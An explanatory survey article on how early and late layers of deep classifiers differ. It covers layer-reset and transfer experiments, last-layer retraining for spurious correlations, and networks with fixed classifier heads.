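# General early layers and class-specific last layers in deep networks: what resetting the last layer shows, and where to act for robustness

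## Features, the last layer, and three ways to reset it

A deep neural network for classification passes an input, such as a photograph, through a stack of layers and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Each layer performs a simple operation with adjustable numbers, called weights, that start out random. Training changes the weights step by step until the network classifies most of a set of labelled examples correctly.

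Researchers often describe a trained network as a division of labour in which the early layers compute features useful for many tasks and the late ones serve the particular classes in the training data. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) describes roughly this view as generally accepted and tests a hypothesis that challenges it. Whether the view is right affects how to repair a classifier that makes errors. Replacing the final step is an easy fix if the old one weighs good features badly, but it can't supply what the features themselves lack.

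### The classifier in two parts

In the notation of Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, the classifier is

$$f(x) = W\,h(x) + b.$$

Here $x$ is the image as a long list of numbers, and $h(x)$ is the feature vector, a list of $p$ numbers. The feature extractor $h$ consists of every layer except the last. The last layer, or head, has a matrix $W$ with one row per class and a vector $b$ with one entry per class. The score for class $c$ is the weighted sum $\langle w_c, h(x)\rangle + b_c$, where $w_c$ is that class's row of $W$. The term "late layers" refers to the last few layers of $h$ and excludes the head.

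ResNet-50, a widely used image network, takes in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers. The final block of $h$ produces 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 values, and averaging each map gives 2,048 features. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) also takes the feature vector just after this averaging in most of its image networks. A two-class head on these features has only 4,098 adjustable numbers, while $h$ has millions.

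Suppose the photograph shows a duck on a pond. The first layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels by the kernel's weights and adds up the products. A kernel with negative weights on its left side and positive weights on its right gives a large output wherever dark meets light along a vertical line, such as where the duck's neck meets bright water. The result is a map of vertical edges. The next layers set negative values to zero, shrink the maps by keeping the largest value in each small square, and slide new kernels over the result. A kernel that combines several edge maps and a colour map can respond to a bill, and a later kernel that combines bill maps and eye maps can respond to a bird's head.

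*Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) gives the standard version of this sequence, from edges, colour transitions and small textures to object parts, and then to features that distinguish the classes. It presents the sequence as expected rather than measured. *DualToken* (2025) illustrates it more directly. Images clustered by features from the sixth layer of one vision network share a colour or a scaly texture, while those clustered by features from its twenty-sixth layer share a subject. *Shallow to Deep* (2026) describes something similar in a model that handles images and text, where attention follows contours in the shallowest layers and picks out whole objects in somewhat deeper ones.

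None of these steps adds information about the photograph, because a layer can only keep or lose what it receives from the layer below (the data processing inequality). Deeper layers make the information easier for a simple classifier to use. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrate this with a picture of a lion and a raw printout of an image file's bytes. The printout contains more information, but a person in the savannah could not use it.

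### Training, freezing, fine-tuning, probing

Standard training goes by the name empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the weights that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta, W, b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(W h_\theta(x_i) + b,\ y_i\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights inside $h$ and $y_i$ is the correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, first turns the scores into probabilities and then charges minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. Because the objective is an average, errors on a rare kind of image cost little.

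Training adjusts $\theta$, $W$ and $b$ together, so the head influences the features. For one image, let $q$ be the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ the vector with a one at the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The loss falls fastest when the feature vector moves in the direction $W^{\top}(y - q)$. Training therefore pushes features towards the current row of $W$ for the correct class and away from the current rows for the other classes. This coupling explains the behaviour of two of the three resets below.

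Freezing a layer means holding its weights fixed while other layers train. Fine-tuning means further training some or all layers of an already trained network, usually on a new task or new data. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the frozen outputs of a chosen layer. Alain and Bengio write it as $\mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$, where $h_k$ is the output of layer $k$ and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The probe measures how well a linear boundary can separate the classes at that depth, without changing the network.

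A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) describes this with two distributions. The model is trained on examples from $P_{\mathrm{id}}$. In-distribution performance is measured on new examples from $P_{\mathrm{id}}$, and out-of-distribution performance on examples from a different distribution, $P_{\mathrm{ood}}$. For example, $P_{\mathrm{id}}$ could be photographs of ducks on ponds and $P_{\mathrm{ood}}$ photographs of ducks in car parks.

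### General is not the same as class-agnostic

The usual description of early layers conflates two properties, being general and being class-agnostic. A layer is general, as opposed to specific, if the features it learned on one task work about as well on another task as features trained for that other task. It is class-agnostic, as opposed to class-discriminative, if its outputs do not yet separate the training classes. Testing generality requires a second task, but a linear probe on the original classes is enough to test whether a layer is class-agnostic.

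The two claims are easy to confuse because both hold for first-layer filters. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, note that nearly all networks trained on natural images learn the same first-layer filters: blobs of colour and striped patches that respond to edges at one angle. These filters suit almost any image task but are not enough on their own to tell a duck from a gull. At the other extreme, each output unit of the head belongs to a single class.

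A layer can be general without being class-agnostic. ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, contains thirteen kinds of cat, from tabby to cheetah. Yosinski and colleagues split the classes at random into two tasks, so each half receives six or seven of the cats on average. A late feature that responds to cat faces would help a network trained on one half tell a tabby from a lorry. It would also help recognize a lynx in the other half, which that network never saw. The feature would therefore both discriminate between classes and transfer. It would transfer less well to a task made up only of vehicles, so Yosinski and colleagues define generality relative to a pair of tasks, as how far features learned on task A can serve task B. They base their layer-by-layer transfer experiment on this definition.

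Conversely, a layer can be class-agnostic without being general. If ducks and gulls appear equally often in bright light, a layer that outputs only whether a photograph is brighter than average is class-agnostic, but it is also useless for nearly every other task. MIT's course notes *Representation Learning* use this one-bit representation as an example of one that is perfectly compact but explains almost nothing. Real networks show milder versions of this. *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap* (2025) plots a network's outputs for real driving scenes and computer-generated copies of them. The points cluster by dataset in the shallow layers, and images of the same scene come together only in deeper layers. Clustering by dataset does not prove poor transfer, but it shows that a layer's outputs can be insensitive to content and still depend on the source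 of the images.

Early layers are also class-agnostic only to a degree. According to *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017), they can separate broad groups of classes nearly as well as the output layer, and only the fine distinctions within a group need deeper layers. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) argue that in sufficiently deep networks the initial layers already make the classes linearly separable.

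Sharper separation of the training classes does not make features better for other purposes either. *Rethinking Few-shot Class-incremental Learning* (2024) reports that deep features cluster the trained classes tightly but separate new classes poorly, while the more scattered features of shallower layers do better on new classes. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) also reports that loss functions that push the ImageNet classes further apart tend to produce features that transfer worse.

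### Reset a layer and test at once

To re-initialise a layer is to replace its trained weights with untrained ones. The word covers three procedures, and they answer different questions.

In the simplest of them, the experimenter resets one layer and measures accuracy without any further training. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, distinguish two versions. The first, for which they reserve the term re-initialisation, restores the layer's starting values, saved before training. The second, which they call re-randomisation, draws new random values from the same distribution as the originals.

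If a network stays accurate after one layer is reset, it did not need what training had changed in that layer, given the other layers as they stand. We can conclude much less from a large drop in accuracy, because later layers have adjusted to the exact outputs of earlier ones. Scrambling a first layer of general edge filters can ruin a classifier as thoroughly as scrambling its last layer. A large drop therefore doesn't show whether the layer's features were general or specific, or whether the layer separated the classes.

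Redrawing the head's weights at random is almost mathematically certain to make accuracy collapse. Suppose we draw all $C$ rows of $W$ independently from one distribution and set the biases to zero. For any photograph whose feature vector $h$ is not all zeros, the scores $\langle w_1, h\rangle, \dots, \langle w_C, h\rangle$ are then $C$ independent draws from the same distribution, so each class, including the correct one, has probability $1/C$ of scoring highest. Expected accuracy is therefore $1/C$ however good the features are, which is 10 per cent with ten classes and 0.1 per cent with a thousand.

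A single random head can score above or below chance, whatever the quality of the features. If the features were so good that all ducks shared one point and all gulls another, a random head would give every duck the same label, and likewise every gull. On a test set with equal numbers of each, accuracy would be 0, 50 or 100 per cent depending on the draw, and 50 on average. Even a score of 100 would be luck, so the new head's accuracy is evidence about the features only after the head has been trained.

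The argument requires the head and the features to be independent, and resetting the head to its original starting values breaks that condition. From the first step of training, the features moved along $W^{\top}(y-q)$ while $W$ was still close to its starting values. They may have aligned with those starting rows, in which case restoring the rows can leave a working classifier. Zhang and colleagues found final layers that tolerate a reset to their own starting values but not to a fresh draw. Results for a "re-initialised" head are therefore ambiguous unless the type of reset is specified.

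### Reset the head and train it alone

Last-layer retraining trains the whole network as usual, then freezes $h$, re-initialises the head (the final linear layer) and retrains it on data held out from the first stage (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*). The head's untrained starting values hardly matter here, because with $h$ fixed the problem is ordinary logistic regression, which has no local minima worse than the global one.

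The new head works with the same features as the old one, so any difference between the two comes from how they weight those features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) use the procedure for this reason in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without defining it, such as the water behind a waterbird. In a simplified example, the feature vector has two numbers. The first, $a$, is $+1$ for a waterbird's body and $-1$ for a landbird's, and the second, $s$, is $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for land. A positive total means "waterbird". A head that computes $a + 2s$ gives a duck on grass $1 - 2 = -1$ and calls it a landbird. A retrained head that computes $2a$ gives it $+2$ and classifies it correctly, using information about the body that was already in the features.

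If the retrained head had also failed, the conclusion would be weaker, because the information might be absent from $h$ or present in a form that no weighted sum can extract. The retraining data also matter. If every waterbird in them sits on water, retraining need not give $a$ more weight than $s$. And with 2,048 features and only a few hundred examples, a linear head can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so only accuracy on new images is meaningful.

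If a new head trained on $h$ succeeds, that does not show whether the original classifier used the information, which layer of $h$ supplied it, or whether it came from the latest training or from earlier training on other data. Some of the information may not require training, since Alain and Bengio point out that layers with random weights can already be useful to a linear classifier. A fair comparison therefore includes a head trained on an untrained $h$.

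### Reset the head and train the whole network

The remaining procedure also starts with a new head but trains every layer. It is the common way to adapt a trained network to a new task, and it shows how good a classifier can be reached from the existing weights. Comparing the result with that of a network trained entirely from random weights also shows how much the existing weights helped as a starting point. The procedure cannot show what $h$ contained beforehand, because $h$ changes during the test, and a good result may depend on features that the network learned only in the second training.

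A bad result is also ambiguous, because the new training can damage good features. Kumar and colleagues analyse this in a solvable model with a linear feature extractor $B$ and a head $v$. Training changes $B$ only along directions that occur in the training inputs.

An example with two inputs and one feature shows the consequence. Let the true rule be $y = 2x_1 + 2x_2$, and let the existing feature be $x_1 + x_2$, which is ideal because a head of 2 gives the rule exactly. In the training data, $x_2$ is always zero. Training the head alone still gives 2, so the classifier is correct for all inputs. If the head instead starts at zero and both parts are trained in very small steps, the feature's weight on $x_1$ grows from 1 to about 1.60 while the head grows to about 1.25. Their product is 2, so the model fits the training data perfectly. But the weight on $x_2$ is still 1, so the model computes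 $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$, which is wrong whenever $x_2$ is not zero, even though training started from an ideal feature.

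## Keeping the first layers and retraining the rest

In the example above, training damaged a feature that was ideal to begin with, which freezing would have prevented. To test how useful a network's early features are for another task, an experimenter can copy its first few layers, freeze them, train new layers on top for that task, and measure the final accuracy. Yosinski and colleagues did this in 2014 with an eight-layer version of AlexNet, the design that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and repeated it for every possible number of copied layers. AlexNet is long out of date, but later studies still use the experiment.

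### The 2014 experiment and its control

The two tasks, A and B, were the random halves of ImageNet described earlier, with 500 classes and about 645,000 photographs each. Yosinski and colleagues trained one base network on each task. They then built new networks for task B by copying the first $n$ layers of a base network, freezing them, and training all the layers above on B from random weights. They tried every $n$ from 1 to 7. The eighth layer is the head, so it was always new.

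In the test networks, called A$n$B, the first $n$ layers were copied from the network trained on A. If A3B classifies B's photographs as well as a network trained on B from the start, the first three layers are general, at least for this pair of tasks. If it does worse, those layers may be specific to A, or the harm may come from the procedure itself, which cuts a network in two and retrains only the upper part.

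Keeping the first layers and retraining the rest can do harm because neighbouring layers adjust to each other during training. Suppose one feature in layer 4 responds to wings and also to glare on water, while another responds to glare alone. Layer 5 can subtract the second from the first and get a clean signal for wings. Neither feature is much use without that subtraction. A new layer 5 could easily relearn one such arrangement, but if hundreds are spread over several layers, training from random weights may settle on something worse. Yosinski and colleagues call this fragile co-adaptation.

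The control networks, B$n$B, measure the harm. They are built in the same way, except that the copied layers come from the network trained on B itself. Features learned on B can't be specific to the wrong task. We also know that a good set of upper layers exists for them, namely the original set. If B3B still falls short of the base network, the cause must lie in the retraining. With $a$ for accuracy on B, the loss in the test splits into two parts:

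$$a_{\text{base}} - a_{AnB} = \underbrace{(a_{\text{base}} - a_{BnB})}_{\text{co-adaptation}} + \underbrace{(a_{BnB} - a_{AnB})}_{\text{specificity}}.$$

In a made-up example, the base network scores 62 per cent, the control 58 and the test 57. Four of the five lost points then come from the cut and one from the features. Without the control, all five would seem to come from the features.

The real base networks reached 62.5 per cent on their 500 classes. The results for the copies were as follows.

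| Layers copied and frozen | Control (copied from B) | Test (copied from A) | Main cause of the loss in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 or 2 | Same as base | Almost the same as base | Hardly any loss |
| First 3 | Lower | Slightly lower | Co-adaptation |
| First 4 or 5 | Lowest | Clearly lower | Co-adaptation |
| First 6 or 7 | Nearly back to base | Clearly lower | Specificity |

So the features of the first two layers were general for these tasks. This was less obvious in advance for the second layer than for the first, with its familiar edge and colour filters. Accuracy fell when three or more layers were kept, but specificity became the main reason only at the sixth layer.

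The control's recovery at the top makes sense, because with seven layers frozen only the head has to be relearned, which is easy. A new head on B's own features did about as well as the old one, while a new head on A's features lost about 8 percentage points. Since the control lost so little at this depth, nearly all of that loss came from the features being specific to A.

The split into two causes is approximate because it assumes that the cut lowers accuracy as much in the test as in the control. This is plausible when A and B are random halves of one dataset, but less certain otherwise. There were also only a few runs per layer, over four random splits into A and B, because each network took nine and a half days to train on one graphics processor.

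### How similar the tasks are, and how much data there is

Random halves of ImageNet are very similar tasks. For a harder test, Yosinski and colleagues split the dataset into 551 man-made and 449 natural classes, sorting 68 borderline classes by hand. With all seven layers copied, accuracy fell by 25 points, compared with 8 for the random halves. The loss also grew faster than it did for the random halves as more layers were copied. This supports defining a layer's generality relative to a pair of tasks.

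Even features learned on the distant task worked better than random ones. When Yosinski and colleagues froze untrained random weights in the first layers and trained the rest, accuracy dropped quickly over layers 1 and 2 and was close to chance from layer 3 on. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the network with three random layers failed to converge, so its score reflects a failure of training and not necessarily a lack of information in the random features. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that other training settings might do much better, and earlier work on smaller networks had found random filters almost as good as learned ones.

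In *Optimal transfer protocol by incremental layer defrosting*, Gerace, Doimo and colleagues (2023) varied task similarity in a more controlled way. Their target was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and their sources were artificial copies of it with the same labels. The crudest copy matched only the average image of each group. A better one also matched how pixels vary together, and the best came from a neural network trained to compress and rebuild the photographs. For each source, they froze the first $l$ layers of a residual network (a newer design in which each block adds its output to its input), reset the rest to new random weights and trained those layers on the target.

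With 384 target images per class, it was best to keep more layers as the copy became more realistic. With the crudest copy, it was best to keep none and train the whole network from random weights, even though target data were scarce. Early layers therefore aren't general for every source. The labels matched here, so a difference in image statistics alone was enough to make keeping even the early layers harmful.

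The best cut also depends on the amount of target data. In Gerace and colleagues' experiments, it moved towards earlier layers as the target set grew, because more data let the network learn its own later layers. In a transfer from ImageNet to breast cancer images, the best cut with 5,000 images per class did about as well as the usual method of training only the head did with 50,000.

The opposite can happen when labels are unreliable. Dar, Luzi and Baraniuk (2022), in *Frozen Overparameterization*, froze between none and all of the stages below the head of a small vision transformer, and gave 20 per cent of the target images wrong labels. Freezing everything except the head worked best with 4,000 target images, but with 640, freezing fewer stages did as well or better. The unfrozen layers started from their earlier trained values, so the study doesn't strictly repeat the 2014 design. But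 it shows that the best place to stop freezing doesn't directly measure where general features end, because it also depends on how much the trainable layers can learn from the target data and how many of the wrong labels they memorise.

### Co-adaptation in later networks

In *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018) repeated the experiment and its controls on a problem without classes. Their networks took a point in a square as input and returned the electric potential at that point due to a charge inside the square. The tasks differed only in the position of the charge. They trained networks with four hidden layers for one position, copied the first layers into networks for another, and divided the loss of the frozen test by the loss of the frozen control. A ratio of 1 means the layer is perfectly general.

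The ratio was about 5 for the first two layers, low enough to count as general within the error, and about 100,000 for the fourth. The third layer's ratio depended on the network's width, falling from about 64 with 8 units per layer to about 18 with 16. This suggests that a layer's position alone does not determine how general it is. A narrow network may have to use its third layer for the particular solution, while a wider one has room to keep that layer more general.

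The order of the layers was the same as in 2014, but co-adaptation was nearly absent. Magill and colleagues saw possible co-adaptation only at the third layer of the narrowest networks. These networks are tiny compared with an image classifier, so their upper layers may be easier to relearn.

Ruan, Gai and Zhang (2025), in *Feature Dynamics as Implicit Data Augmentation*, took a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, froze its first block or its first two, re-initialised the deeper layers (they do not specify which untrained values they used) and retrained them on the same task. Accuracy on clean test images fell from 92.0 per cent to 91.2 with one block kept and to 91.5 with two. They also measured the error on CIFAR-10C, which contains the test images with fifteen kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths. The average error rose from 31.6 per cent to 32.6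 with one block kept and to 32.9 with two. Ruan and colleagues describe this as a 3–4 per cent drop in accuracy, but 3–4 per cent is the relative increase in error; accuracy fell by 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points.

This experiment repeats the 2014 control but not the 2014 test, because the task never changes. It measures how much performance drops when the network is cut and the later blocks are retrained, but not whether the kept blocks are general. The drop was small. I would not read much into which of the two variants did better, since they differ by 0.3 points on each measure, in opposite directions.

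Yosinski and colleagues attributed the shortfall in their control to optimisation, because training the new upper layers did not reach a solution as good as the old one. Ruan and colleagues suggest a different cause. In ordinary training the early features keep shifting, so the deeper layers are trained on many slightly different versions of each image and become able to handle that variation. Layers retrained on frozen features get only one version of each image, and may fit the training images equally well but do worse on new ones. To support this, Ruan and colleagues froze the early layers halfway through a 300-epoch training run, without resetting anything, and found slightly lower and less stable test accuracy than when all layers kept training. Both explanations fit the 2014 control, since it measured accuracy on images outside the training set.

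### What fine-tuning the copied layers adds

Yosinski and colleagues also ran every network without freezing the copied layers, so these trained along with the new ones. In the control, this removed the drop in performance at the middle layers. In the test, networks that started with layers from A unexpectedly did better on B than networks trained on B alone. The gain averaged 1.6 per cent over all cuts, and 2.1 per cent when the networks kept at least five copied layers.

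The simplest explanation for the gain is that the networks had learned from twice as many photographs, and that 450,000 further training steps did not erase the effect. Longer training does not explain it, because the fine-tuned control trained just as long and the gain over that control was still 1.4 per cent. Magill and colleagues looked for the same gain in their networks and found none.

A gain after fine-tuning is weaker evidence for general features than success with frozen layers, since copied weights can help training in other ways. *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (Yu and Guth, 2026) shows this with tasks that have nothing in common to learn. Yu and Guth trained a seven-layer network to memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 images, then trained it to memorise a different random set. After a warm-up of about five epochs (passes through the training data), each extra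 epoch on the first set saved about one epoch on the second. Even training on images of random pixels sped up learning on the later task.

To locate the effect, Yu and Guth kept one type of weight and reset all others to their original starting values. Keeping only the head preserved much of the speed-up. But the head's weights had grown almost 24-fold in overall size, and the benefit disappeared when Yu and Guth scaled them back. The benefit from the convolutional layers survived the same rescaling. Part of it came from the covariance of their weights, which describes the combinations of inputs that the kernels weight most heavily. These results measure how fast one small network memorises, not its accuracy on new images, so they don't overturn the 2014 gain. Weight size is also an unlikely explanation for that gain, because the fine-tuned control in the 2014 experiment started from fully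 trained weights too.

*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2022) compares three starting points for networks that are then fine-tuned in full: random weights, weights copied from ImageNet training, and random weights drawn to match the mean and variance of each ImageNet-trained layer. The third keeps the scale of the trained weights but discards the features, which helps separate the effect of the features from the effect of the scale.

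For ResNet-50 on 224,316 chest X-rays, the three starts scored almost the same, with 0.796 for ordinary random weights, 0.800 for copied weights and 0.794 for matched statistics (on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On 3,662 photographs of retinas, scored by agreement with the correct grades, copied weights reached 0.888, against 0.845 and 0.848 for the two random starts. The features themselves therefore helped noticeably only when data were scarce.

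### Repetitions on transformers

Matsoukas and colleagues also tested DeiT, a vision transformer. Transformers can combine information from all parts of an image from the first block on, and they have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks. DeiT depended far more on the copied features. On the retina photographs, it scored 0.684 from ordinary random weights, 0.721 with matched statistics and 0.894 with copied weights. It also gained clearly on the chest X-rays.

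When Matsoukas and colleagues copied only the first blocks and filled the rest with matched random weights, most of DeiT's gain came from the early blocks. In a further test, its first five blocks did about as well as all twelve. In the convolutional networks, the gain was spread evenly over the depth on small datasets, and there was almost no gain on large ones. The usual view that early layers are useful and late ones replaceable came from convolutional networks, but it fitted the transformer better.

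Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) came closest to repeating this experiment for language, in *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*. They took BERT, a twelve-layer transformer trained to fill in missing words, kept its first $k$ layers, reset the others to random weights and fine-tuned the whole network on a new task. The tasks were to judge whether a film review is positive or negative, whether a sentence is acceptable English, and whether a passage answers a question. Most of the benefit came from the early layers when there were many training examples, but the middle and later layers mattered more when there were few. The best number of layers to keep shifted in the same way in the residual networks of Gerace and colleagues.

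Linear probes on BERT's first six layers scored close to chance on all three tasks, but keeping those layers and resetting the others led to large gains after fine-tuning. So a layer can be valuable for a task without separating its classes, which is the practical difference between a general layer and a class-agnostic one. The useful layers differed between tasks. For the question task, nearly all the benefit came from the first four layers, while performance on the sentiment task dropped most when the middle layers were lost.

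Tamkin and colleagues also kept all twelve trained layers but shuffled their order before fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. On average, accuracy fell almost to that of a network with random weights, so the benefit of the trained layers depended on their order. This resembles the co-adaptation found in 2014, but the measurement is different. Neither transformer study froze the copied layers and retrained the rest on the original task, so their results can't separate losses due to co-adaptation from losses due to specificity, as the 2014 control did.

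## Resetting one layer without retraining

Every experiment in the previous section retrained the network after changing it, so the results partly reflect how well the retraining went. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by resetting one layer at a time, either to the values it had before training or to new random ones, and measuring the error on test images without retraining.

Zhang and colleagues call a layer "ambient" if resetting it barely changes the error, and "critical" otherwise. (The 2022 journal version uses "robust" instead of "ambient".) They set no numerical threshold because the contrast in their results was sharp enough without one.

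### Fully connected and VGG networks

The simplest network in the study classifies MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes. It has three hidden layers of 256 units and a head, all fully connected. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained weights of any one layer with fresh random values, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Resetting a layer to the values it had before training did the same only for the first layer. Resetting any one of the others, including the head, had little effect on the error.

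Zhang and colleagues measured how far each layer's weights had moved from their starting values, and the distances did not obviously match the pattern of critical and ambient layers. It is therefore unclear whether resetting the upper layers changes little because training hardly moved them. The evidence from VGG16, an older convolutional network with a plain stack of layers, is mixed. Its ambient upper layers had moved less than the others on average, but some individual weights in them had moved a long way.

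Upper layers tolerated a reset better in wider networks. This effect also appeared on CIFAR-10, which is harder than MNIST, but it was weaker. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a large network with an easy task can do most of the necessary learning in its first layer, while the other layers in effect apply random transformations to the result. VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 had more critical layers than the small MNIST network, but these were again at the bottom, and the top layers were ambient.

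### Residual networks

In ResNets, the critical layers are spread throughout the network. A ResNet consists of several stages, each made of residual blocks. Most blocks add their output to an unchanged copy of their input, so the signal still gets through if the block's contribution is useless. The first block of a stage changes the size and number of the feature maps, so it has to transform the copy too. Zhang and colleagues found that each stage behaves like a small VGG network, with its critical layers at the beginning.

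The other blocks were often ambient, and when resetting one to its starting values did little harm, resetting it to fresh random values also did little harm. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the unchanged copy of the block's input, which probably outweighs what the block adds. The table gives their error rates in per cent. The second column of figures gives the average error after resetting one block to its starting values, excluding the first block of each stage, where the critical layers tend to be.

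| Data and network | Trained normally | One block reset | Blocks never trained | Blocks removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-152 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, resetting a block added 3.8 percentage points of error on average, but the standard deviation was 5.36, so some blocks must have mattered far more than others. In ResNet-152, the average increase was only 0.7 points. Each block is a smaller part of that network, and neighbouring blocks can presumably compensate for most of the effect of resetting it.

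The last two columns give results from two experiments on these blocks as a group. In one, Zhang and colleagues left all the blocks at their starting values throughout training. In the other, they removed the blocks and trained what remained, which is the same short network whatever the original depth. The short network did nearly as well as the full ones on CIFAR-10 but 7 to 10 points worse on ImageNet, so blocks that seem dispensable individually can still matter a great deal together.

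Resetting several layers at once supports the same conclusion. In a fully connected network with five hidden layers, each layer above the first was ambient, meaning that resetting it alone to its starting values had little effect on accuracy. Resetting all of them together ruined the classifier, but resetting every other layer did much less harm. About half the layers could be reset together, provided that trained layers remained between them.

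Zhang and colleagues trained their main networks without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's outputs), because both put further pressure on the weights. Leaving them out made the networks less accurate, with ResNet-50's error on ImageNet at about 35 per cent instead of 25 per cent. The pattern of critical and ambient layers remained when they added the two techniques, but for many layers, resetting to the weights from the end of the first epoch did more harm than resetting to the untrained weights. The first epoch may move some layers a long way, and later training may bring them partly back. The measured distances fit this explanation on CIFAR-10, but the link was unclear on ImageNet.

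### The last layer and its starting values

Unlike the ambient residual blocks, the head can tolerate being reset to its initial values but not to new random ones. This contrast is clearest in the MNIST network. Zhang and colleagues report it for ResNets too, but they do not separate CIFAR-10 from ImageNet, and their table of error rates covers only residual blocks. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a head with a thousand classes tolerates a reset to its initial values as well as one with ten.

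The likely reason, as noted earlier, is that the features trained against those particular starting weights. At the beginning of training, the network gives all $C$ classes roughly equal probability, so for an image of class $c$ the direction $W^{\top}(y-q)$ is

$$w_c - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} w_k,$$

where the $w_k$ are the starting rows of the head. So from the first steps, training pushes the features of ducks towards the random row that happens to belong to ducks.

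Suppose there are 512 features, and each starting row has random entries of $+1/\sqrt{512}$ or $-1/\sqrt{512}$, so its length is 1. Two such rows are almost at right angles, with a typical inner product of about plus or minus 0.04. If training adds ten times the duck row to a duck's feature vector, the duck score under the starting head rises by 10, while the other scores change by about 0.4. Restoring the starting head therefore still gives the right answer. Under a freshly drawn head, every score, including the one for ducks, changes by about 0.4 up or down, so the answer is a guess.

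The example leaves out that the head also changes during training, and the features then move along its new rows. How well the initial head works at the end depends on how much of the features' movement is still along its original rows. Late in training, the features of each class also cluster tightly around their mean (neural collapse), which probably helps because even a roughly correct head can then tell the classes apart.

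### Networks whose last layer never trains

If features can adapt to a random head, it should be possible to leave the head untrained throughout training. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018) tested this in *Fix Your Classifier* on networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. They cite Hardt and Ma (2017), who kept a head at its initial values while training on CIFAR-10 and lost no accuracy.

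Hoffer and colleagues replaced the head's weights with a fixed matrix whose rows $q_c$ have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another. They obtained it from random numbers, without reference to the images or classes. They also scaled each feature vector to length 1, so that the score for class $c$ is

$$\alpha \left\langle q_c, \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert} \right\rangle + b_c.$$

Training can still adjust the biases $b_c$ and a single number $\alpha$, which multiplies the inner product for every class. The network needs $\alpha$ to make confident predictions. A feature vector that points exactly along the correct row has an inner product of 1 with that row and 0 with the others. With ten classes and zero biases, softmax turns these scores into a probability of 23 per cent for the correct class. Setting $\alpha = 10$ raises that probability above 99.9 per cent.

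They also propose a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$ and whose rows are again at right angles. The version with four rows is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the second class, this head adds the first and third features and subtracts the second and fourth. These signs don't depend on whether the class is ducks or gulls, so the feature extractor has to produce features that make the sum largest for images of the second class. For a network with more features than classes, one takes a larger Hadamard matrix and keeps one row per class. The matrix is practical because a computer can generate it when needed and apply it by adding and subtracting.

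The validation accuracies below compare a learned head with a fixed one. Hoffer and colleagues do not say which kind of fixed matrix they used for each fixed-head accuracy.

| Network and data | Learned head | Fixed head | Head's share of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 93.14% | 0.07% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.73% | 77.67% | 4.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.3% | 75.3% | 8.01% |
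| DenseNet-169, ImageNet | 76.2% | 76% | 11.76% |
| ShuffleNet, ImageNet | 65.9% | 65.4% | 52.56% |

The largest loss of accuracy was half a percentage point, in a network designed for small devices that has more than half its weights in the head. On CIFAR-10, the network with the fixed head had a considerably higher error on the training images, but not on new ones. Hoffer and colleagues suspect that a network normally fits some difficult training images by making their feature vectors longer, which it can't do when the vectors are rescaled to length 1.

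A fixed head sets the boundaries between classes in arbitrary places, so the layers below must learn features that put each class on the correct side. Image classifiers of this kind reach practically the same accuracy when almost all the learned separation happens below the head. It is therefore misleading to picture them as general features followed by a last layer that separates the classes on its own. In an ordinary network, both the head and the layers below it learn, and the accuracies do not show how much each contributes to the separation.

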